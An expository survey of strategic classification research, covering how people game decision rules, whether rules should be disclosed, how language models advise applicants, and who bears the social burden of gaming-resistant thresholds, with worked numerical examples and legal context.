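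Most of these answers fit a pattern found in psychological research on probabilities, where people treat large probabilities as smaller than they are and small ones as larger. Suppose a résumé has a weight of 75% and a cover letter 25%. The best division is eight hours on the résumé and two on the letter, which adds 25 points to the weighted score. Someone who perceives the weights as 64% and 36% will spend six hours on the résumé and four on the letter, and gain 23.75 points. This is a clear mistake, but it loses only 5% of the possible gain. The share of people who miss the exact best response can therefore make behaviour look further from the theory than it is. If there is a pass mark, however, falling one point short can mean rejection.

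Misperception may not explain every error. The task involved some arithmetic, it took about five and a half minutes, and participants were advising an imaginary relative. When the weights were similar, those who answered badly all spent too much time on the résumé, which had started with a lower score than the cover letter. They may have wanted to fix the weakest part of the application, whatever the algorithm rewarded.

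Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that a learner can lose as well as benefit when agents are bad at gaming. In the earlier example with a true cutoff of 0.6, a learner that expects gaming sets the threshold at 0.8, so a qualified person who starts at 0.65 has to move up to be accepted. If they misread the rule and stop at 0.79, the learner wrongly rejects them. Mistakes help or hurt the learner depending on whether they mostly keep out unqualified or qualified people. In some cases the learner does worse than it would with perfectly rational agents, even if it accounts for the actual agents' biases.

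### What goes wrong when everyone responds exactly

Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that the best-response assumption also causes problems within the theory. It predicts that people will cluster exactly at the threshold and leave a gap just below it, a pattern that real data often don't show. They also prove that if even a small share of people don't respond, retraining may have no stable rule to settle on.

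The threshold example shows why. Suppose that changes are cosmetic and starting scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If everyone responds exactly, a threshold of 0.8 makes no mistakes, so retraining has no reason to move it. Now suppose 1% of people ignore the rule:

- At 0.8, the learner rejects the qualified people between 0.6 and 0.8 who didn't move. Nobody unqualified is in that range, so retraining lowers the threshold to 0.6 to let them in.
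- At 0.6, almost everyone who started between 0.4 and 0.6 moves up to the threshold. The learner now wrongly accepts 19.8% of the population, so retraining raises the threshold slightly to exclude them, and they follow it.

No other threshold is stable either. If the threshold is above 0.6, the learner can always correct some mistakes by lowering it to 0.6 and accepting the qualified people who didn't move. If it is at 0.6 or below, everyone crowded at the threshold is unqualified, so the learner can always do better by raising it. One person in a hundred is enough to remove every stable rule, although the best achievable error hardly changes.

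Their third objection is that, within a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, assuming exact best response provably leads the learner to the rule with the greatest social burden on qualified people. In the example, a learner that assumes everyone games would choose a threshold of 0.8. If 60% of people don't respond, that threshold wrongly rejects 12% of the population, while 0.6 would wrongly accept only 8% and place no burden on qualified people.

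Jagadeesan and colleagues propose an alternative, noisy response, in which each person responds to a slightly mistaken idea of the rule. If the threshold is 0.8, some people stop at 0.77, some go on to 0.83, and some wrongly decide that it is out of reach. Because their scores spread out, a small change in the threshold causes only a small change in the data. The convergence results for retraining need this kind of smoothness. Noise can also make stable rules possible again and lower the social burden of the best rule.

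A model with noise also fits the Kenyan data better, although the noise there was in people's ability to manipulate, not in their beliefs about the rule. When Björkegren and colleagues removed these differences in ability from their model, it predicted the errors of published rules no better than a model in which nobody responded. With too much noise, it predicted them worse than the no-response model did.

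In the college application task, most people erred in the same direction, so random noise does not describe their mistakes. If everyone underestimates the most important feature, their errors don't cancel out, and a learner that allows only for random errors will still overestimate how much effort people put into that feature.

### Asking a language model what to do

An applicant who can't work out a good response can now ask a language model for one. Xie and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 people in each of five settings, using existing datasets. They gave three OpenAI models a description of the decision and the person's features, but not the rule, and asked how the person should divide their effort. They then compared the average rise in people's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the rise under a theoretical best response:

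| Setting | Theoretical response | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |
| Loans | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

The language models' advice sometimes raised scores more than the theoretical best response did. The best response balances the score against the effort, while the models sometimes recommended more effort than the higher score was worth.

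In the loan setting, GPT-5's advice barely raised scores. It was to reduce debt, earn more and use less of the available credit, as a financial counsellor might suggest, but the bank's rule gave these changes almost no weight. The rule, which the researchers had fitted to past data, happened to reward people for having more real estate loans, and most of the effort in the theoretical response went into that.

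Whether the advice made them better borrowers depends on what determines repayment, and Xie and colleagues simulated two possibilities. When a neural network trained on the same data determined who was qualified, GPT-5's advice raised the average probability of being qualified by 9.2 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the theoretical response. When the bank's own rule determined who was qualified, GPT-5's advice lowered the probability by 0.2 points and the theoretical response raised it by 0.1. We can't tell from the data which simulation is closer to the truth, because none of these borrowers changed anything.

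The theory also predicted the same response for everyone in a given setting, because the rule was linear and everyone faced the same costs. The language models gave different people different advice, and usually spread the effort more evenly over the features. A learner that relied on the theory would have predicted the average rise in scores roughly correctly in most settings, but would often have been wrong about what a particular person would do. Adding noise to the theory wouldn't fully correct this because, as Xie and colleagues point out, noisy responses still centre on a single point.

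All of this assumes that people follow the advice completely. A real applicant might ignore the suggestion to earn more, or ask a follow-up question. The newest of the three models dates from August 2025, so current models may give different advice.

### When polish becomes cheap

Language models can also do some of the work of responding, which changes its cost. In the threshold example, a threshold of 0.8 keeps out every unqualified person because raising a score costs 5 per unit. If a new tool reduces the cost to 2, people can raise their scores by 0.5 instead of 0.2. The threshold would have to be 1.1 to keep out the same people, but scores only go up to 1. Anyone who starts at 0.5 or above can now reach the top score, so the feature, which was useful only because it was hard to fake, can't separate the unqualified people in that group from the qualified ones at any threshold.

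Written job applications may have lost their value in this way. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where workers send employers written proposals for jobs. They used a language model to measure how closely each proposal was tailored to the job. Before language models became available, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored proposals, but afterwards they were not. These choices by real employers suggest that they no longer saw a tailored proposal as a sign of a good worker.

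To estimate who lost, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model of the market to the data and simulated what would happen if written applications revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often than before language models, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The losers were the most able workers, who could once show their ability by writing a careful proposal, and the employers who could no longer find them.

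These percentages describe an extreme case in which writing carries no information, so they don't measure what has happened on the platform. The simulation also changes only what employers can learn from an application. It doesn't account for workers who use the same tools to do the job itself better, whose labels might also have changed.

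## Should the decision rule be disclosed?

The Nairobi experiment supports secrecy, since both rules became less accurate when people saw the formula. But secrecy also keeps people from working towards what a classifier rewards, and the student borrowers who got reminders to look at their FICO scores paid late less often.

Kleinberg and Raghavan pointed out that secrecy also tends not to last. In Germany, members of the public donated data to OpenSCHUFA, a project that tried to reverse-engineer the secret score of the credit bureau SCHUFA. Podimata notes that researchers have proposed several models of people who know only part of a rule, but none has become standard. The case for disclosure depends a good deal on the model chosen.

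### The price of opacity

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) considers a learner that makes its rule robust to gaming and then keeps it secret. Applicants estimate the rule from the features of some other people and the decisions those people received, then respond to their estimate. The price of opacity is the learner's error when people respond to the estimate minus its error when they respond to the true rule.

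In the earlier example, people with scores of 0.6 or more are qualified, changes are cosmetic and nobody will raise their score by more than 0.2. A published threshold of 0.8 therefore classifies everyone correctly. If the learner hides the threshold and applicants believe it is 0.79, everyone who starts between 0.59 and 0.79 moves up to 0.79 and falls just short. The learner then rejects all the qualified people who started below 0.8, a fifth of the population. The true and estimated thresholds give different results only for scores from 0.79 to 0.8, which covers 1% of starting scores, but everyone who responds ends up in that range. If applicants instead believe the threshold is 0.81, the learner wrongly rejects only the 1% of people who start between 0.6 and 0.61, who give up because they think the threshold is out of reach.

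Ghalme and colleagues use the term "enlargement set" for the people who get a different decision because the rule is secret. They prove that everyone in this set would be accepted under disclosure and is rejected under secrecy. Secrecy hurts the learner whenever the set is more than twice as large as the error under disclosure. For example, suppose the published rule misclassifies 5% of people, and secrecy changes the decision for 20%. At most 5 of those 20 percentage points can be corrected mistakes, so at least 15 are new ones, and the error rises by at least 10 points.

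Secrecy can also help, especially if the learner has not prepared for gaming. With a threshold of 0.6, a learner that discloses its rule wrongly accepts 20% of the population. If people believe the threshold is 0.59, the gamers all fall short and the learner makes no mistakes. But if they believe it is 0.61, the learner still wrongly accepts 19%. Secrecy is therefore risky, because the learner can't observe people's error in advance. Ghalme and colleagues show that a learner that knew how people would misjudge its rule could account for this and learn in much the usual way.

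A 2021 study tested a robust rule on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, with simulated applicant responses. Hiding the rule raised its error rate by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had only a few examples to learn from. The increase was still about 4 points when each had 4,096 examples, far more than anyone could collect from friends. The labels were Prosper's own risk scores, so the test measured how well the rule reproduced those scores, which may differ from how well it predicted repayment.

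The Prosper data also include a social network, which let the researchers simulate what each user would learn from their contacts. One user would have got a loan without changing any features. But nearly all of this user's contacts had been turned down, which led the user to make a change that resulted in a rejection. Another user could have changed enough to be approved but had few contacts, wrongly concluded that the change would be too hard, and didn't try.

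### When the rule keeps changing

When a learner updates its rule, people may keep responding to the old one. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study agents who arrive one at a time. If the rule is secret, each agent responds to a weighted average of all past rules, with each rule given *γ* times the weight of the one that followed it. Agents respond almost only to the most recent past rule when *γ* is near 0, and weight all past rules almost equally when *γ* is near 1.

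An example adapted from the paper shows the effect of memory. A university has many departments, and applicants can submit either an essay or a portfolio. The university should accept essays in every department except one, where it should accept portfolios, but it doesn't know which one. It starts by accepting essays everywhere. Eventually it wrongly accepts someone in the exceptional department and corrects the rule there. If it publishes the correction, qualified applicants submit portfolios from then on, and the university makes only one mistake. If it doesn't, qualified applicants keep submitting essays because essays used to be accepted, and the university keeps rejecting these applicants until the memory of the old rule fades. This takes on the order of 1/(1 − *γ*) applicants, or about 10 if *γ* is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99.

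Keeping the rule secret can also hide people's true features from the learner. Someone who knows they can't meet a published rule has no reason to change anything, so the learner sees their true features and can learn from the mistake if it wrongly rejects them. Someone guessing at a secret rule may change their features and still be rejected. The learner then sees only the altered features, which several kinds of people could have produced.

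The bounds depend on four quantities. Let *d* be the number of mistakes that a learner can't avoid in the worst case when nobody responds (its technical name is the Littlestone dimension), and *N* the number of candidate rules. Let *k*<sub>out</sub> be the largest number of profiles that any one person can present, and *k*<sub>in</sub> the largest number of starting profiles that can lead to the same presented one. Up to constant factors, the worst-case numbers of mistakes are:

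| | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| Published rule | *k*<sub>out</sub> *d* |
| Secret rule, guaranteed by an algorithm | the smaller of *k*<sub>in</sub> *k*<sub>out</sub> *d* ln(*k*<sub>in</sub>*k*<sub>out</sub>)/(1 − *γ*) and *N* |
| Secret rule, unavoidable in some problems | the smaller of *d*/(1 − *γ*) and *N* |
| Secret rule, unavoidable in some problems when people remember only the last rule | *k*<sub>in</sub> *k*<sub>out</sub> *d* |

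The algorithm behind the first part of the second row keeps each rule until it has made several mistakes with it, which gives people time to adjust to it. Only then does the algorithm learn from the latest mistake.

These are worst-case results for learners that don't randomise, on problems where some rule would make no mistakes if everyone responded to it. They show that secrecy can multiply a learner's mistakes, but give little evidence of how often it does. The model also assumes that agents know every past rule exactly, so it fits a university system that publishes last year's cutoffs better than a lender that has never published anything.

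### Telling people part of the rule

A learner can disclose part of its decision rule. For example, an employer can tell candidates which topics will come up in an interview, and a lender can say that it ignores collateral. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) model this kind of partial disclosure in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*. Agents start with shared beliefs about which rule the learner might be using. The learner truthfully tells them that its rule is in a smaller set, and they update their beliefs and respond.

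One of their examples has two applicants, one unqualified with a score of 0 and one qualified with a score of 0.4. An applicant gains 1 from being accepted and loses 1 for each unit they raise their score. Both applicants think there is a 20% chance that the threshold is 0.1, a 10% chance that it is 0.5 and a 70% chance that it is 0.7. The actual threshold is 0.5.

| What the learner reveals | Unqualified applicant | Qualified applicant |
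|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Moves to 0.7, accepted | Moves to 0.7, accepted |
| The threshold is 0.5 | Moves to 0.5, accepted | Moves to 0.5, accepted |
| The threshold isn't 0.7 | Moves to 0.1, rejected | Moves to 0.5, accepted |

Once the learner has ruled out 0.7, the other two possibilities have probabilities of two thirds and one third. The unqualified applicant does better by spending 0.1 for a two-thirds chance of acceptance than by spending 0.5 for certainty. The qualified applicant already has the two-thirds chance and needs to spend only 0.1 more to be certain. With the same information, therefore, only the qualified applicant crosses the threshold.

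This works because a true statement makes the unqualified applicant more confident in a false belief. It probably would not work for long, since later applicants would notice that nobody with a score of 0.1 gets in.

A vaguer announcement can also substitute for a stricter threshold. In the larger example, raising a score costs 5 per unit, and here the bank uses a threshold of 0.7. Before the bank announces anything, people think the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9.

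| What the bank says | Who moves | Wrongly accepted, if the change is cosmetic | Wrongly rejected, if the change is cosmetic | Qualified afterwards, if the change is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is 0.7" | People between 0.5 and 0.7, to 0.7 | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| "It is between 0.65 and 0.8" | People between 0.6 and 0.8, to 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Nothing | Nobody | 0% | 10% | 40% |

Raising a score by 0.01 costs 0.05. Within the narrow range, each 0.01 increase improves the chance of acceptance by nearly 7 percentage points, so anyone who finds it worthwhile to start raising their score continues to the top of the range. Over the wide range, the same increase adds only 2.5 points, so nobody raises their score. A bank that announces the narrow range gets the same accuracy as with a threshold of 0.8, and qualified people bear the same costs as under that threshold, including those between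 0.7 and 0.8 who would have been accepted without doing anything.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, for thresholds of this kind, full disclosure never leads to more wrongful rejections than any partial disclosure, and silence never leads to more wrongful acceptances than full disclosure. A lender that mostly fears defaults therefore has some reason to withhold its rule, while a university that mostly fears missing good students should publish its rule. Finding the announcement that makes the classifier most accurate is NP-hard for arbitrary beliefs, but can be done efficiently when people consider every possibility equally likely. The learner also has to know what people believe, which a bank would struggle to find out.

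These accuracy results all treat responses as gaming. The last column of the table shows that if the change is real, plain disclosure gives the best result of the three, because people between 0.5 and 0.6 can see that the standard is within their reach.

### Deciding by lottery

A learner can publish a rule that leaves part of the decision to chance instead of hiding a fixed rule. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a small example. Half the population is unqualified and scores 1, and the other half is qualified and scores 2. Moving from 1 to 2 takes effort equal to half the value of acceptance. Any fixed rule ends up treating everyone alike, so it is right half the time. If the learner instead accepts everyone who scores 2 and tosses a coin for everyone who scores 1, moving up raises the chance of acceptance from 50% to 100%. That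 gain is worth no more than the effort, so nobody moves and the learner is right 75% of the time.

They measure a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus what qualified people spend on responding. They prove that, under mild conditions on costs, some rule that gives nobody a reason to change achieves the highest possible efficiency. In the example with a true cutoff of 0.6, the learner could raise the chance of acceptance steadily from 0 at a score of 0.5 to 1 at a score of 0.7. Nobody would gain by changing their score, and the learner would misclassify 5% of people. A fixed threshold of 0.8 makes no errors, but qualified people's spending to reach it averages 0.1 across the whole population. The randomized rule has an efficiency of 0.95, compared with 0.9 for the threshold.

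Braverman and Garg point out that the law may require applicants with identical features to get identical outcomes, which would rule out a lottery. The learner also has an incentive to abandon the lottery. Once applicants have chosen not to game the rule, it can see their true scores and would do better to accept exactly those with 0.6 or more. Braverman and Garg prove that this incentive exists for every lottery that is more accurate than the best fixed rule. Applicants who expect the learner to abandon the lottery will start gaming again. Competition between universities makes the problem worse, because someone with an even chance at each of three has an 87.5% chance of getting into at least one.

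Their alternative is to make the features themselves noisier, for example by restricting what information institutions may collect. An institution can't go back on this so easily. They give examples in which noise improves accuracy and equalises it between groups that find it easier or harder to change their features. These examples use only a single feature and well-chosen noise.

Neither remedy suits a learner that wants people to improve, because removing the reason to game removes the reason to study too.

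### When some groups know more than others

People often learn about a decision rule from friends and relatives, so what they know about it depends on their social circle. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) models groups that see only the features and scores of their own members. If a feature doesn't vary within a group, the group's members can't tell whether the rule rewards it, and Bechavod and colleagues assume that they put no effort into it. The learner knows what makes people qualified and chooses the linear rule that produces the largest total improvement across all groups. The paper proves that this rule can still make one group less qualified than before.

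For example, suppose a scoring rule for job applicants uses schooling and work experience, and a year of experience actually adds twice as much to a person's ability as a year of schooling.

- In the first group, everyone has the same amount of experience, so members can see that schooling raises scores but learn nothing about experience. They also have to give up a year of work for every extra year of schooling.
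- Members of the second group can see the whole rule, and they can increase either feature cheaply without giving up the other.

With suitable costs, the rule that produces the largest total improvement weights schooling and experience in a ratio of 1 to 4. It gives schooling some weight because the second group gains from it. The first group sees only the weight on schooling, so its members replace work with schooling and lose two units of ability for each one they gain. If they had seen the whole rule, they would have worked more and become more able. The learner could protect them by giving schooling no weight, but the second group would lose more than the first would gain.

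Bechavod and colleagues also show that every group improves under some conditions, such as when the groups' costs are similar. Regulations commonly require a single rule for everyone, so learners often can't avoid the problem by using a different rule for each group.

More transparency doesn't always narrow the gap between groups. Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, give two groups the same noisy information about a rule but make changes cheaper for one of them. Suppose the rule has one feature with a weight of 1, and people take whatever noisy weight they see at face value. If changing the feature by *Δ* costs ½*Δ*² in the first group and *Δ*² in the second, their average net gains are:

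| Variance of the noise | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

As the noise grows, the advantaged group loses more, because its members can change more easily and so tend to overreact to bad information. Avasarala and colleagues find that when people weigh the information against their earlier beliefs, the gap stays bounded and is often smallest at an intermediate level of transparency. A small gap is a poor goal in itself, because the gap in this table disappears when neither group gains anything from its efforts.

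### Advice that learners keep to themselves

A rejected applicant may care more about what to do next than about the rule. Research on recourse usually assumes that the learner will give this advice. The assumption seems reasonable, since a bank gains when an applicant pays off debt and becomes a good borrower, but Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2025) argue in *To Give or Not to Give?* that the bank may still prefer to withhold it.

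Advice describes a profile that the bank would accept, usually one that only just qualifies. If an applicant posts the advice on a forum, others can copy that profile on their own forms without changing anything about themselves. Profiles of successful applicants circulate too, but most are further from what a rejected person could plausibly report. In the model, the bank gains 1 for every loan that is repaid and loses 1 for every default. If one person follows the advice and repays while two others copy the profile and default, the bank would have done better to give no advice.

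Chen and colleagues simulated this on three datasets, about law students, incomes and German borrowers, and assumed that each accepted profile or piece of advice had a 70% chance of becoming public. As the bank advised more people, a smaller share of rejected applicants made real changes and a larger share lied. Withholding advice also does harm, because it makes it harder to get accepted honestly and leaves lying as the only option for some people. These harms often differed between groups defined by race, gender or age.

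The remedy they study is a subsidy, such as free financial training. If real change costs someone 0.6 and lying costs 0.5, that person lies, but a subsidy of a quarter brings the cost of change down to 0.45. Large subsidies reduced the differences between groups in who made real changes. Smaller ones sometimes increased them, because only people who already found change fairly cheap could take advantage. (Whether learners should equalise the cost of recourse between groups is a separate question.)

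These simulations used random costs for lying and for real change, so they show that a bank can have a reason to withhold advice, but not how many banks do. The bank in the model also can't check what people report. A bank that can verify debts or income could safely give advice about those.

### What the law requires

Laws that require decisions to be explained differ in what they make decision makers disclose. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles rejected credit applicants to the specific main reasons for the decision. A lender can't just say that they didn't reach the qualifying score. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually used, but the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason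 without saying what length would have been enough.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a similar question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused someone a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that data protection law entitles such a person to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula would not satisfy this duty, but explaining how far changes in the person's data would have changed the result might. A company that invokes trade secrets has to show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

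The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to significant decisions in areas the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, hiring and university admissions. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest. Applicants are unlikely to get much use out of the right before then, since it covers only those systems.

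| Duty | The rule itself | Reasons for one decision | An action that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit notices | No | Yes, the main factors | No |
| EU data protection law, after C-203/22 | No, only its principles | Yes | Possibly, if the explanation covers how different data would have changed the result |
| EU AI Act | No | Yes, the main elements | No |

The explanation that the Austrian case allows may still not give a person recourse, because the data that would have changed the result might include their age, which they cannot change. SCHUFA has promised to go further than any of these duties requires. In 2025 it announced a new score, based on 12 criteria, that people would be able to recalculate themselves.

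In Cohen and colleagues' model, a notice of reasons would count as a partial release, because it tells people which features matter but leaves the threshold vague. None of the duties to give reasons requires those reasons to be causes of the label, so an accurate notice can still lead a rejected applicant to open credit cards they won't use.

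## Who bears the cost when a classifier is made harder to game?

A lender that has to explain its decisions can still guard against gaming by requiring a higher score. In the earlier example, a stricter threshold kept out everyone unqualified, but some qualified people then had to spend almost as much as acceptance was worth. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) study how large this burden gets and who bears it.

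They define social burden as the average, over qualified people, of the cheapest way to get accepted:

*B(f)* = E[ min<sub>*z*: *f(z)* = 1</sub> *c(x, z)* | *y* = 1 ].

The total includes each qualified person's cost of getting accepted, even if they wouldn't make the effort. Someone who faces a cost of 1.5 for acceptance worth 1 will give up, but still adds 1.5 to the total. Milli and colleagues prefer this to a measure of people's actual net gains because it doesn't assume that anyone responds optimally. They leave out unqualified people because getting a loan they can't repay may harm them.

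### The trade-off with accuracy

To compare rules, Milli and colleagues place everyone on a single scale, the outcome likelihood, which is the probability that a person with given features is qualified. They assume that changing one's features costs nothing if this likelihood falls or stays the same, and that raising it costs more the larger the increase.

Under this assumption, every rule works like a threshold on the outcome likelihood. Suppose a bank accepts only three profiles, with likelihoods of 60%, 75% and 90%. The 60% profile takes the least effort to reach, so everyone who needs to change aims for it. The bank accepts the same people, and they spend the same effort, as if it had accepted anyone with a likelihood of at least 60%.

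If nobody gamed the classifier, the most accurate threshold would be 50%, which accepts people who are more likely to be qualified than not. When people game it, some with worse odds also reach that threshold. Raising the threshold excludes those with the worst odds first, so accuracy improves. Accuracy peaks at the highest threshold that someone with even odds can still reach. Above that, the classifier starts to reject people who are probably qualified. Raising the threshold never reduces the burden, because a higher threshold is at least as hard for everyone to reach.

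The earlier population with an S-shaped outcome law can illustrate this. Raising a score costs 5 per unit, and a score of 0.6 means even odds of being qualified. If all changes are cosmetic, the results are:

| Threshold | Likelihood at the threshold | Accuracy after gaming | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 69.2% | 0.04 |
| 0.6 (ignores gaming) | 50% | 77.7% | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 73% | 83.9% | 0.22 |
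| 0.8 (most accurate) | 88% | 86.3% | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 83.9% | 0.76 |

A threshold of 0.9 is hard to defend, since 0.7 is just as accurate and puts less than a third of the burden on qualified people. A threshold of 0.5 burdens them even less, but is less accurate than doing nothing about gaming. That leaves 0.6 to 0.8. The threshold recommended in most work on strategic classification is at the top of this range, where each added point of accuracy comes with more burden. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 adds about 6 points of accuracy and 0.12 of burden, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 adds about 2 points and 0.21 of burden.

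Milli and colleagues argue that the right choice is often somewhere in between. After a natural disaster, for example, people who need aid would struggle to change their features, but false claims use up aid that others need. They add that when retraining settles below the most accurate threshold, as it did for the bank that stopped at 0.7, qualified applicants bear a smaller burden.

An obvious objection is that this analysis counts all effort as waste. Milli and colleagues fix each person's label before anyone responds, and they concede that the burden may be acceptable if the rule also leads unqualified people to improve. If the changes people make in this population do alter their qualifications, the most accurate threshold is a little lower and the share of people who end up qualified peaks at about 0.67, so the case for a strict rule is weaker. The burden column stays the same, because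 it depends only on where qualified people started. In the simpler example with a sharp cutoff at 0.6, real change removes the trade-off, because a threshold of 0.6 makes no errors and places no burden on anyone already qualified.

The trade-off also depends on the assumption about costs. If cost depends only on likelihood, a qualified and an unqualified person with the same likelihood always face the same cost. In practice, a learner may find a requirement that qualified people can meet more easily. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) instead bases costs on the distance between features. Its learner announces several possible rules and later uses one of them, and people make a change only if it would satisfy all of them. On synthetic data with simulated responses, a single published rule trained to anticipate gaming reached 88.4% accuracy, while announcing three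 possible rules reached 99.2% with a lower burden. The gain came from choosing the rules together rather than from vagueness itself, since adding another possible rule to a fixed list can only make acceptance harder to guarantee.

### Two ways to be at a disadvantage

Milli and colleagues call the difference in burden between two groups the social gap. They prove that the gap grows as the threshold rises if one group is disadvantaged in either of two senses.

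The first is a disadvantage in features, which means that qualified members of one group tend to have lower outcome likelihoods than qualified members of the other. Suppose careless applicants make more grammatical errors, so an employer treats errors as a bad sign. Careful applicants who aren't native speakers make errors too, and look less qualified than they are. If 40% of the qualified people in their group fall below the threshold, compared with 20% of qualified native speakers, then raising the threshold slightly adds twice as much to their group's burden. (This assumes that each unit of change costs everyone the same. The theorem also covers some other kinds of cost.)

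The second disadvantage is a higher cost of changing features. If every change costs one group *κ* times as much as the other, and their qualified members start with the same features, the gap is *κ* − 1 times the burden on the group with lower costs. In the table, a second group with a cost of 10 per unit instead of 5 would have twice the burden at every threshold, so the gap would grow from 0.10 at a threshold of 0.6 to 0.43 at 0.8. Milli and colleagues give the example of universities that stop the tenure clock for a year when academics have a child. The policy widened the gap between men's and women's tenure rates, and the suggested reason is that men got more research done during the year.

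Milli and colleagues' 2019 case study used 301,536 credit scores from a 2007 US Federal Reserve report, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. A borrower counted as unqualified if they fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the following 18 to 24 months. Lenders typically required a score of 58 for their best interest rates. Among borrowers who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, which put them at a disadvantage in features. The researchers then simulated the cost of raising a score. The social gap grew with the threshold at every cost per point they tried, and it grew faster when they assumed that raising a score was harder for Black borrowers. The difference in scores comes from real data, but the costs were not measured, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

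Whether the gap keeps growing also depends partly on the measure. If researchers measure people's net gains instead of social burden, the disadvantaged group still does no better than the advantaged group, but the gap needn't keep growing. If nobody can reach the threshold, for example, both groups gain nothing and there is no gap between them.

Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025) later applied social burden to recourse in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*. They define the burden on a group as the share of its qualified people whom the classifier rejects, multiplied by the average cost to those people of getting the rejection reversed. Suppose that average cost is 0.5 in both groups, but the classifier rejects 10% of qualified people in one and 30% in the other. The groups pass the usual test of fair recourse, which compares only the average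 costs, but their burdens are 0.05 and 0.15. The paper's training method reduced the burden on every group in real datasets without reducing overall accuracy. The paper doesn't model gaming, however, so this result doesn't contradict the trade-off that Milli and colleagues proved.

Group averages can also hide differences between individuals. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) points out that any fixed threshold treats some nearly identical people differently, such as those who started at 0.59 and 0.61 in the running example.

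### One rule for groups with different costs

When some people can change their features more easily than others, the difference affects who gets accepted as well as how much money or effort people spend. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies a learner that has to publish one rule for two groups, one of which can change its features more easily. The model also allows some features to be harder to change than others. For instance, a student can pay for test preparation but can't alter last year's grades.

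In the running example, suppose people in both groups are qualified if their original score is 0.6 or more, and any changes they make are cosmetic. Raising a score costs group A 5 per unit and group B 10 per unit, and people can raise their scores by up to 0.2 in group A and 0.1 in group B. The threshold that classifies perfectly is then 0.8 for group A and 0.7 for group B.

| Threshold | Group A wrongly accepted | Group B wrongly rejected |
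|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 10% |

A threshold below 0.7 would wrongly accept more people in both groups, and one above 0.8 would wrongly reject more people in both. So the learner should choose a threshold from 0.7 to 0.8, however it weighs the two kinds of error. In that range, every false positive is in group A and every false negative is in group B. Hu and colleagues prove that this holds for a single feature whenever higher values cost more to reach, and for several features when costs are linear. The learner in their model knows everyone's costs and the true cutoffs, but it still makes these errors because it must apply one rule to both groups.

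Here, costs are linear and the groups are the same size, so the total number of errors is the same at every threshold in the range. If points near the top of the scale cost more to gain than points lower down, the strictest threshold in the range produces the fewest errors, all of them in group B.

Hu and colleagues also fix the labels in advance. If the changes people make really improve their qualifications, those in group A who reach the threshold deserve to get in, so the false positives disappear. A threshold of 0.8 would still wrongly reject a tenth of group B, but a learner could avoid this by choosing 0.6. Even then, fewer people in group B would end up qualified because of the difference in costs. Hu and colleagues warn that real improvement may make matters worse, since inequality that began with unequal costs can come to look justified.

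### How a subsidy can backfire

If high costs keep group B out, the learner could pay part of them. Hu and colleagues show that this subsidy can hurt the group it is meant to help. In their main example, people in group A are qualified at scores of 0.4 or above, and people in group B at 0.3 or above. Scores are spread evenly and the groups are the same size. The learner weighs false positives and false negatives equally and also counts part of its subsidy spending as a loss.

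Without a subsidy, the learner has two main options. A threshold of 0.398 classifies group B perfectly and wrongly accepts 12.8% of group A. A threshold of 0.546 classifies group A perfectly and wrongly rejects 13.0% of group B. The lower threshold is slightly better, so the learner chooses it.

Now the learner offers to pay 44% of group B's costs. More of group B can reach the higher threshold, which would wrongly reject only 4.8% of them, so the learner switches to it:

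| | No subsidy | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.398 | 0.546 |
| Group A wrongly accepted | 12.8% | 0% |
| Group B wrongly rejected | 0% | 4.8% |
| Cost to someone in group B who starts at 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.99 |

Nobody in either group gains, and some people in both lose. Some qualified members of group B are no longer accepted, and those who change their features spend more on it than before, even after the subsidy. Group A faces a higher threshold without a subsidy. Only the learner is better off, because it makes fewer errors.

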